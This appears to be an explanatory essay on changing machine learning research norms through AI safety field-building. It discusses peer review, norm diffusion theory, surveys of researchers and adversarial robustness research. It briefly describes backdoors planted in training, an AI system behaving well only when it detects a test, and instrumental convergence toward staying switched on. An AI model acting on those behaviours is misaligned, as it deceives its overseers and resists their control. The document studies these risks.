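# Changing machine learning research norms through long-term AI safety field-building

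## What are research norms, and how could they be changed?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error or behaviour their makers never intended. Field-building means enlarging or improving a research field through courses, mentoring, events, prizes and institutions, rather than by doing the research itself.

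Much AI safety field-building trains specialists, but some is aimed at practitioners, the people in universities and companies who build or train machine learning systems without specialising in safety. Its supporters hope that if practitioners come to take certain precautions for granted, the systems they build will be safer. That change could take years or decades, so the value of the plan depends partly on when transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives. Estimates of that date, called timelines, differ widely.

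### How machine learning research works

Machine learning researchers usually publish their results as short papers. A typical paper proposes a method and reports its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers who have never met compare their work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used a large neural network to beat every rival on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Other groups soon replaced their own methods with neural networks, and Google hired all three men in 2013. This is about as fast as research practice ever changes in this field, and the score was enough to bring it about without a campaign.

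Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. The three most prestigious are NeurIPS, whose name is short for Neural Information Processing Systems, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and ICLR, which stands for International Conference on Learning Representations. Each meets once a year. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set 6 May as the deadline for papers and 24 September as the date for decisions.

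Peer review, in which other researchers judge each paper, takes place between those dates. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook makes reviewing double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers bid for papers they want to read, write their reviews and discuss them with the authors, who may answer but may not yet revise the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and writes a summary judgement. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) notes that all three conferences run this process on the website OpenReview. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines give reviewers four general headings: quality, clarity, significance and originality. Safety is not one of them, and NeurIPS deals with possible harms separately through a code of ethics and a checklist.

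ICML (2026) received 24,661 papers and accepted 6,552. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 and accepted 5,290. In its retrospective on the year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four each. According to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), submissions grew by 7,922, or 68%, in a single year, while the number of reviewers grew by 18%. The number of area chairs roughly doubled, from 823 to 1,634, so at least about half had not been area chairs the year before. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, describe the same pressure on reviewing in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, and ICML (2026) now requires authors with four or more submissions to review unless exempt.

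Reviewers learn what to expect of a paper largely from other reviewers, and newcomers are arriving faster than experienced reviewers can teach them. This growth also gives the few chairs who write the submission rules unusual influence over norms. Acceptance is also a less reliable sign of quality than outsiders may suppose. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences accept misleading or wrong work and sometimes single it out for praise.

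Researchers from universities and companies mix freely in machine learning. ICML describes its participants as academic and industrial researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers and students. NeurIPS requires authors to declare every affiliation from the past three years, including consulting for as little as one day a week. Students bring the ways of working they learn at university into companies, including the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. Methods also spread through papers and shared code. But a company can use published research without publishing its own, and peer review does not apply to work that nobody submits.

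### What makes something a norm

A research norm is a shared expectation about how research should be done, which colleagues maintain through approval and criticism even where no rule enforces it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define norms as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They explain that a norm can be detected when someone breaks it, because others disapprove and whoever broke it feels obliged to justify themselves. When the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, for example, it showed that it recognised a norm against mines even though it went on using them. Norms that everyone has absorbed are harder to detect because people don't comment on them.

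That makes norms hard for outsiders to see. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, lists 54 cases in which an AI reviewer objected to something the paper's subfield accepts or expects. In one, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis choices well enough for others to reproduce the result. Such criticisms were typically accurate by a general standard, but the AI lacked knowledge of what the field treats as normal. Conference standards are also partly unwritten. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs defended their decisions as consistent, on balance, with the standards established in earlier years.

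Take one practice, testing a model on data it did not see in training. A model can score very well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers set some data aside and report the score on that. A researcher who reported only the training score would meet disbelief from reviewers and some embarrassment among colleagues, and that is the norm at work. The same practice could rest on other supports:

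- A legislature could fine makers of diagnostic software who test it only on the patients whose records they trained it on. That is a law.
- A company could refuse to release a model until a second team had tried it on fresh data. That is a company rule, and it binds nobody outside the company.
- Training software could set a tenth of the data aside before it starts. That is a tool, and more exactly a safe default: it makes the safe choice automatic, so that the user need not remember it.

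Someone who uses the tool does the right thing even if they have never thought about the matter, whereas following the norm requires them to know about it, care and find the time.

Testing models on unseen data is also an example of a norm that everyone can sincerely support while the practice it protects weakens. Researchers who try a hundred versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score have, in effect, fitted the model to the test. Language models learn from so much of the web that their training data may already include the test questions.

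Organisers tend to add rules and tools when a norm stops holding by itself. Few researchers ever needed a rule against citing papers that don't exist. Then authors began writing with language models, which sometimes invent references, and ICLR found many submissions for 2026 that cited nonexistent documents. ICLR had already made authors responsible for anything a language model contributed. It now also used software to check references against databases and the web, had at least three people look at every flagged paper, and rejected the confirmed cases outright. Human review was necessary because the software often flagged genuine references, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated.

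NeurIPS has also begun to enforce its reviewing norms. It now withholds reviews of late reviewers' own papers, and reserves the right to reject papers by grossly negligent reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that polite requests and guidance are unlikely to improve matters, and proposes credits that researchers would earn by reviewing and spend at later conferences. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) calls for enforced writing standards for things like acronyms and readable abstracts, with open-source tools to check them at submission. These proposals show that some researchers are no longer satisfied with requests and guidance, even on matters much smaller than AI safety, but they don't show that enforcement works.

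### How a norm could spread

Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from the group that first holds it to a wider profession. The possible routes differ in whom they reach and how much pressure they put on people to adopt the norm.

Courses and textbooks reach people before their habits set. A student who learns in the first term to keep test data out of training may never think of doing otherwise. But it may take years before that student decides how a company trains its models. Teaching can also reach people already at work. NeurIPS (2026) is giving a day of its 2026 meeting to lessons on recent technical ideas and will put the teaching materials in an open repository. The permitted subjects include techniques for alignment (making a model do what its makers intend).

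Submission rules work much faster, since everyone who wants to publish has to meet them by the next deadline. But authors can sometimes meet them without changing their practice. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact, but tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject the paper. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a Computing Research Association working group, found such policies more common in some subfields than in others. The group worried about the extra work for authors, reviewers and organisers, many of them volunteers. It also pointed out that researchers who take more care may publish less and so look less productive to a promotion committee.

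Whether researchers adopt a norm then depends largely on reviewers' habits. When reviewers repeatedly ask for the same missing experiment, researchers learn to include it, even if no rule requires it. They also learn that they can ignore a checklist if reviewers skip it.

Benchmarks and prizes change what researchers compete for, and a safety benchmark that attracted researchers as strongly as ImageNet did would have a large effect. But an activity can gain prestige without producing many papers. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge promotes research into whether published results hold up. *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers' page for the event, traces it from ICLR in 2018 to an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The track accepted 16 papers, compared with thousands in the main programme. However, authors may have become more careful without writing reproduction papers themselves, which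 a count of papers would miss.

Employers can also change norms by hiring for a skill. If a company asks candidates how they would test a model for dangerous behaviour, students will learn to answer. Public failures may have the strongest influence, since a real accident persuades people whom lectures would not. But nobody can plan on an accident, and people may draw only a narrow lesson from it. AI safety researchers want to prevent the worst accidents, so waiting for one of those to change norms would defeat the purpose.

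### What theories of diffusion predict

In the 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers drew together some 500 studies of how new practices spread. Rogers argued that people adopt a practice more readily when it has a clear advantage over the old one, fits what they already do, is simple, can be tried on a small scale and has benefits that others can see. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then quick, then slow again as only the reluctant remain. Even a good innovation like hybrid seed corn took more than ten years to spread in Iowa, and in the first years most farmers planted only part of their land with it. In Los Molinos, a village in Peru, a two-year campaign to get people to boil their drinking water largely failed because the villagers thought of boiled water as something for the sick.

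If Rogers's account applies to machine learning, practices that raise benchmark scores should spread quickly, while practices that use extra computing time to prevent accidents that would harm other people should spread slowly and in weakened form. The account would be a poor guide to this field if such precautions spread as fast as better training methods.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. First, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass. After that tipping point, the norm "cascades" as others imitate the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform and want legitimacy and self-esteem. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Their main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more adopted in the next twenty years.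 Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure.

That last contrast makes the theory testable. If the theory is right, research groups should adopt a safety practice before the tipping point only where someone in the group is pushing for it, while groups without such an advocate should adopt it afterwards too. Researchers who leave out an expected test should also start explaining why, which would be a sign of a norm even while few people follow it.

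The tipping point is less useful for forecasting. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach one, and the 1930 tipping point is much easier to find on a graph of suffrage laws than it would have been to predict in 1900. Both theories expect a successful norm to start slowly, but a failing norm can also start slowly. Supporters of a campaign therefore cannot use "it is still early" as evidence for it unless they say in advance what they expect to see, and by when.

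### Four stages of uptake

Finnemore and Sikkink keep the strength of a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The same separation helps in judging whether a safety norm has taken hold, because what people say is much easier to count than what they do. We can judge how far a norm has spread using four stages: people know a concept, mention it in their work, change their methods, and produce systems that behave differently. The invented figures below illustrate the arithmetic for 1,000 practitioners who each build one system.

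| Uptake stage | Share of those at the stage before | Practitioners remaining | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the concept | 80% of all 1,000 | 800 | Surveys, exams |
| Mention it in their work | Half | 400 | The text of papers |
| Change their methods | A fifth | 80 | Code, records of experiments |
| Produce systems that behave differently | Half | 40 | Tests of the finished systems |

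Forty systems in 1,000 change, or 4% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04). A survey would find that 80% of practitioners know the concept, and a search of papers would find it in 40% of them. Both figures would be correct, but using either to estimate the effect on systems would badly overstate it.

The example also shows where extra effort would help most. Teaching the concept to the remaining 200 people would raise the final figure from 4% to 5% at best. Doubling the share who change their methods, from a fifth to two fifths, would raise it to 8%. In a field where only one practitioner in twenty had heard of the idea, however, teaching would be the obvious place to start.

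People also don't need to go through the stages in this order. An engineer at a company that publishes nothing may change methods and never mention it. An author may fill in a required statement about a risk they don't understand. A safe default can let people skip the first three stages. If 300 of the 1,000 practitioners use a software library whose makers turn on a precaution by default, and it alters half of the resulting systems, 150 systems change. That is nearly four times as many as in the table, and the people who built them may never have heard of the concept.

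## Why might persuading ordinary researchers make AI systems safer?

Courses, conference rules and benchmarks all take effort, so somebody has to show that ordinary practitioners are worth it. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside made the fullest case in 2022, under the name Pragmatic AI Safety. Their argument rests on five claims:

1. Machine learning researchers are unusually good at solving technical problems once someone has turned the problem into a task with a score.
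2. Many safety problems can take that form.
3. Accidents also depend on the habits and incentives of the people who build a system, so safety culture matters as much as technique.
4. Most of those people are outside the safety movement, so the movement has to reach them, including the ones in China.
5. Safety research on that scale must avoid making AI more capable as a side effect.

### Turning safety into problems with a score

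The main evidence that the field can solve problems is its record. Within about a decade, researchers produced programs that colour old photographs, predict how proteins fold and beat professionals at poker. Hendrycks and Woodside attribute much of this progress to benchmarks, which let researchers notice even small improvements.

They also had a reason to invest in people rather than techniques. New methods in this field regularly make old ones obsolete, and by 2022 almost no language-processing technique from before 2018 still mattered. Someone who worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have written an algorithm that would be useful in 2022, but they could have trained students who were professors by then or built a dataset that people still used.

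To recruit such people, someone had to describe safety in terms they already used. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the subject into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment, and systemic safety (reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as weak cybersecurity). For each area, they explain why the problem matters and list projects a researcher could start on. One project concerns backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face-recognition system that controls a door might work correctly except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The paper suggests a contest in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors. A security researcher could take part and publish the results without having any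 opinion on whether AI could wipe out humanity.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took on that larger worry directly. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They borrow the vocabulary of industrial safety, in which

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being built further from houses, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. The multiplication sign only means that the three interact.

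They also count reliability in "nines", k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance that things go right. A 90% chance is one nine and 99.99% is four. For most products, engineers can stop at some acceptable number. But if a permanent catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, civilisation lasts about 100 years on average. One more nine cuts the yearly chance to 0.1% and raises the average to about 1,000 years, and another raises it to about 10,000. On this view, steady improvements in reliability, which mainstream researchers know how to make, are extremely valuable. This calculation depends on the yearly risk staying constant. The argument also depends on reliability gained on today's models carrying over to the much stronger systems that could cause such a catastrophe, which is harder to believe.

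Some dangers are also hard to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed cars to evade emissions monitors. An AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test would get an excellent safety score, and people who are good at raising scores might not notice the problem.

### Why culture might matter as much as technique

Hendrycks and Mazeika define safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs that a system's creators hold about safety. They think it is a mistake to trace each accident to a single root cause. Tired operators who ignore alarms, a safety team without a budget and pressure to release on time all make accidents more likely, even if none directly causes one. Many of these factors depend on whether people care. An audit will find little if engineers treat it as a form to fill in, while an engineer who cares may run an awkward test that no rule requires.

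They also argue that safety needs attention early. Both papers cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the most safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Both also give the example of the Internet, which has needed patches ever since because its designers gave little thought to security. The 75% figure may not apply to AI, since the report dates from 1984 and is about acquiring aircraft, and an AI company can retrain a model far more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a wing.

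Hendrycks and colleagues use Boeing as an example of competition undermining safety. The company accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The researchers conclude that economic incentives and regulation won't be enough, and that a strong research community could help by making safety cheaper. But aviation had a much stronger safety culture than machine learning has ever had, and commercial pressure still overcame it, so the example also counts against their argument.

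Competition is also one reason to include Chinese researchers. If only American researchers took burdensome precautions, their employers might fear falling behind. Some Chinese scientists already take part in international work on safety. The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a broadly agreed list of research topics, includes Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But Yao and Zhang are senior figures who chose to take part, so their presence is weak evidence about the habits of ordinary Chinese engineers.

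### How safety research grew apart from academia

Safety researchers are poorly placed to reach the wider field because they have spent years talking mainly to one another. Much of the early work on alignment grew up outside universities, around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, was warning that people might lose control of AI, but many neural network researchers saw him as part of an older school. In 2016 a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on AI safety, and open mockery of the topic became rarer. Even so, a researcher might listen politely to the argument that AI could kill everyone and then go back to discussing computer vision. Such researchers had reached only the first stage of uptake, which is knowing the concept.

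David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". The article also explains why safety researchers had little desire to stay in academia. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university computer science department can afford. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to wait that long. Safety researchers therefore built their own forums, training programmes and prizes. Much of the money came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors and Transformer's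 main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024.

This arrangement made research quick, and most of the results are free to read. According to Transformer, it also meant less outside scrutiny and less of the trust that academic science enjoys. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing there: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. None of these reasons involves hostility from mainstream researchers, and safety researchers could remove at least some of these obstacles with little effort.

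The gap seems to be narrowing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a very popular topic among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. But those applicants want to become specialists, so the increase is weak evidence about whether a student who goes on to build recommendation software will do anything differently.

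### The split between safety and ethics research

AI ethics researchers are also trying to change the habits of machine learning researchers. They study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Some of them think the focus on existential risk takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system.

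Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers.

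They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two authors from the same side. Random pairing would give about half, since the two sides have similar numbers of collaborations. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. Both measures show a split between the two sides, at least in co-authorship.

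Their evidence is weaker for the further claim that the connection between the two sides is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the sides, but with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. Dividing the authors into two camps may also exaggerate the separation, since 51% of those in the network had used keywords from both lists.

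A more important limit for norm diffusion is that the study compares safety researchers with ethics researchers, who together wrote about 6% of the papers collected. A campaign to change ordinary practice would mostly target the people who wrote the other 94%. The study also leaves out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so the safety researchers it covers are those who were already willing to publish in mainstream venues.

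Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more hopeful in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found that ethics and safety researchers both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend that the two groups work together on shared problems, without expecting either to give up its outlook. That seems promising for some norms. For example, both groups could ask researchers to document how they tested a model, even if they disagree about which failures matter most.

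### Persuading the few people who decide

A rival strategy would bypass most researchers. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) distinguishes "macro" appeals to the whole field from "micro" efforts to persuade particular leaders, and is more optimistic about the latter. A small fraction of researchers produce half of the progress in AI, a few corporations pay for most of it, and a few companies and governments control most of the computing power. If the head of a frontier lab is convinced that a precaution is necessary, the company can apply it to its next model, while a thousand convinced students may have no influence on that model. The case for persuading leaders gets stronger as AI development becomes more concentrated.

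The micro strategy also lets campaigners see whether they have persuaded a particular person and quickly change their approach if they haven't, whereas norm diffusion gives no such early signal. Ruthenis points out that most experts have already heard the standard argument about AI risk and rejected it, so repeating it is unlikely to help, and a failed attempt can make the next one harder. An argument that addresses one person's actual objections has a better chance, and if it works, that person's views may trickle down to everyone else.

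Ruthenis admits that persuading leaders has a weakness, because a change in technology can replace them. Most of the top figures in the rule-based AI of earlier decades lost their positions when machine learning took over. Convinced leaders also face pressure from competitors and investors. Putting safety-minded people inside the companies doesn't fully solve this. Many safety researchers already work at frontier labs, but a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar there than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that the company's review of publications affected which projects people were willing to take on.

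Ruthenis also gives one of the best arguments for changing ordinary practice. Suppose someone finds a technique that reliably solves alignment but needs 10% more computing power and is tricky to set up. People would have to apply it carefully every time they trained a powerful model. Leaders can order this and pay for it, but they can't watch every experiment, so whether engineers do it properly would depend on what they and their colleagues consider normal. The two strategies therefore depend on each other more than they first appear to, and Ruthenis recommends a mixture.

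Ruthenis also calculates that if there are 49 other AI researchers for every one who works on safety, and each of the 49 gave 2% of their time to safety, the total effort would roughly double (49 × 0.02 = 0.98). Ruthenis isn't sure of the ratio. Few people could do original research in 2% of a 40-hour week, which is only 48 minutes, but they could run a standard test or check a dataset. The calculation therefore supports spreading precautions more than it supports spreading research.

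Readers of the essay objected that even an industry that took the risk seriously would still have to solve the technical problem, and that someone outside it might eventually build a dangerous system anyway. This objection applies to both strategies. On this view, persuasion gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use it.

### Could outreach make AI more capable?

Broad outreach might also speed up the work that worries safety researchers. People who hear a talk on the dangers of powerful AI also hear how powerful it could become, and some may decide to build it. Safety research can also raise capabilities, meaning a model's general ability to do tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of training language models on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so training that looks like alignment work can also make the models smarter.

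One proposal is for researchers to measure two things whenever they introduce a safety method: how much it improves safety, and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy on ImageNet. The method counts as progress on safety specifically only if it improves safety more than the gain in capabilities alone would have. The most cautious researchers would aim for no gain in capabilities at all. Without some check like this, a large movement could easily turn into safetywashing.

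Ruthenis would compare each project with what the researcher would otherwise have done, rather than aim for zero capability gains. Someone who was going to spend the year making models more capable does no extra harm by working on safety instead, even if the work has some commercial use. Commercial usefulness might even help, because companies would need little persuasion to adopt the results.

The disagreement depends partly on who the outreach reaches. Ruthenis's comparison works well for people who already build AI systems, but much less well for a student who would otherwise have become a doctor and contributed nothing to AI capabilities. Suppose a popular course draws 100 such students into the field, and 15 go into safety while 85 take ordinary AI jobs. The course has then added 85 people to the workforce that makes AI more capable. Whether it was worthwhile depends heavily on whether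 those 85 work more carefully than the people they join. Outreach to existing practitioners avoids most of this problem.

### What AI researchers think about safety

Surveys can show whether these practitioners are likely to listen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers for forecasts, including the probability of extremely bad outcomes. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) let researchers name their biggest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked a much smaller group how far they agreed with nine statements.

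| Survey | Sample | Response rate | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading venues, October 2023 | 15% | Chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the exact question |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, June–July 2024 | 7.6% started it; the analysis used 4.3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk; 4% named alignment and control |
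| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | 10% | Technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |

Taken alone, one of these results could suggest that nearly all AI researchers worry about catastrophe, and another that almost none do. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. The open question therefore measures priorities, and a low figure on it doesn't mean that researchers dismiss the risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the survey team, reports that the 3% figure was similar in universities and industry.

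Each side has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a suspicion that funders linked to effective altruism influenced how Grace's group, AI Impacts, framed its questions. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers think existential risk is a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 15% response rate of the group's survey and puts the rate for O'Donovan's survey at 4%. In all three surveys, at least 85% of the people contacted gave no usable answer. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people who were worried about AI might still have been more likely to reply.

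The surveys suggest that many researchers are receptive to safety work but still have the basics to learn. Most of Grace's respondents wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority, and only 17% of Field's agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. In Field's sample, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned, which Field takes as a reason to teach them. But concern could equally lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

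These opinions may also be out of date. In the 2022 survey by Grace's group, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

It is also easy to agree with a general statement about safety. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

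## Did adversarial robustness research change how systems are built?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to fool it. Many mainstream machine learning researchers took up this problem, so it is a natural precedent for people who hope to spread other safety norms. It is a favourable precedent because the problem had a clear definition, a score and an obvious connection to security. Vaguer safety ideas would probably spread less well.

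### Why the problem attracted so many researchers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a mathematical study of the problem, gives the example of a photograph of a panda. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it as something else.

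*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave adversarial examples their name and reported that changes to a picture could make a network give almost any answer, even when the changes were too small to see. A picture altered to fool one network also tended to fool others, including networks with a different design or different training pictures, so the weakness couldn't be an accident of one badly trained model.

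In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple sums. A picture contains thousands of colour values, and thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can add up to a large change. They also trained a network on adversarial examples and found that it made fewer mistakes on ordinary handwritten digits. At that stage, it seemed possible to make networks robust without making them less accurate on ordinary inputs.

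Some researchers worried about attackers, because companies were starting to use neural networks in cars, face recognition and malware detection. Others wanted to know what the networks had really learned. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that an attacker can often make a network that outperforms humans no more accurate than random guessing. Anyone with a trained network and a public set of pictures could work on the problem. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put the number of papers on it at more than 3,000.

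### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training does the same, but on examples that the computer has first altered to be as damaging as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

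It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change, so x + δ is the altered picture.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A common choice lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about the altered picture.
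- "max over δ in S" means finding the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible.
- E is the average over all the pictures the network might meet.
- "min over θ" means choosing the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Without δ, the formula describes ordinary training. In practice, the computer searches for damaging changes to a batch of pictures, adjusts the network to do better on them, and repeats. This takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes a search. Mądry and colleagues also found that a robust network has to be considerably larger than one that only classifies unaltered pictures.

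Mądry and colleagues' best networks got more than 89% of handwritten digits right under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% of pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. If the worst-case loss in the formula is tiny, no allowed change can fool the network, but this guarantee depends on the search finding the worst change. They had good experimental evidence that the search came close, and they invited other researchers to try to break their networks.

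### How researchers learned to test defences

Nobody can try every allowed change to a picture, so researchers attack a network and count how many pictures it still gets right. The count is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack might lower it. An author who attacks a new defence half-heartedly will therefore report a better result than one who tries hard.

Many early defences did well because they disrupted the standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended that anyone proposing a defence also test it against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete with full knowledge of how it works. The paper compared this step to the final test of a model on unseen data.

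Researchers quickly adopted the recommendation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that researchers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and broke all of them, finding that most gave no extra robustness.

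The attacks they used needed no new techniques. Defence authors had often reused an "adaptive" attack that broke some earlier defence, without fitting it to their own. So the norm had spread through the subfield in about three years, but in a weakened form. Authors had changed their methods, which is the third stage of uptake, without producing systems that behaved differently. Every team had published its code or supplied it on request, another norm that limited the damage by making the flaws much easier to find.

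RobustBench turned part of the norm into a shared tool. Its organisers fix the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change, and run the same four attacks on each network themselves. They exclude some kinds of defence, such as those that rely on randomness, because standard attacks don't test them reliably. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench partly allows for this by flagging suspicious results and inviting outsiders to try their own attacks.

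In 2021 the best network on the leaderboard got 66.56% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under attack. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a later analysis of the same leaderboard, the best network got 75.28%. That is a large improvement on 46%, even allowing for differences between the attacks. But after years of work by a very large field, the best network still failed on about a quarter of the pictures in a simplified version of the problem.

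### What reached practitioners

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Only five organisations had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, even though 22 of the 28 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the figure in the paper's introduction is 25 of 28). One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing. Many analysts assumed that Google or Facebook had already made the popular machine learning libraries safe.

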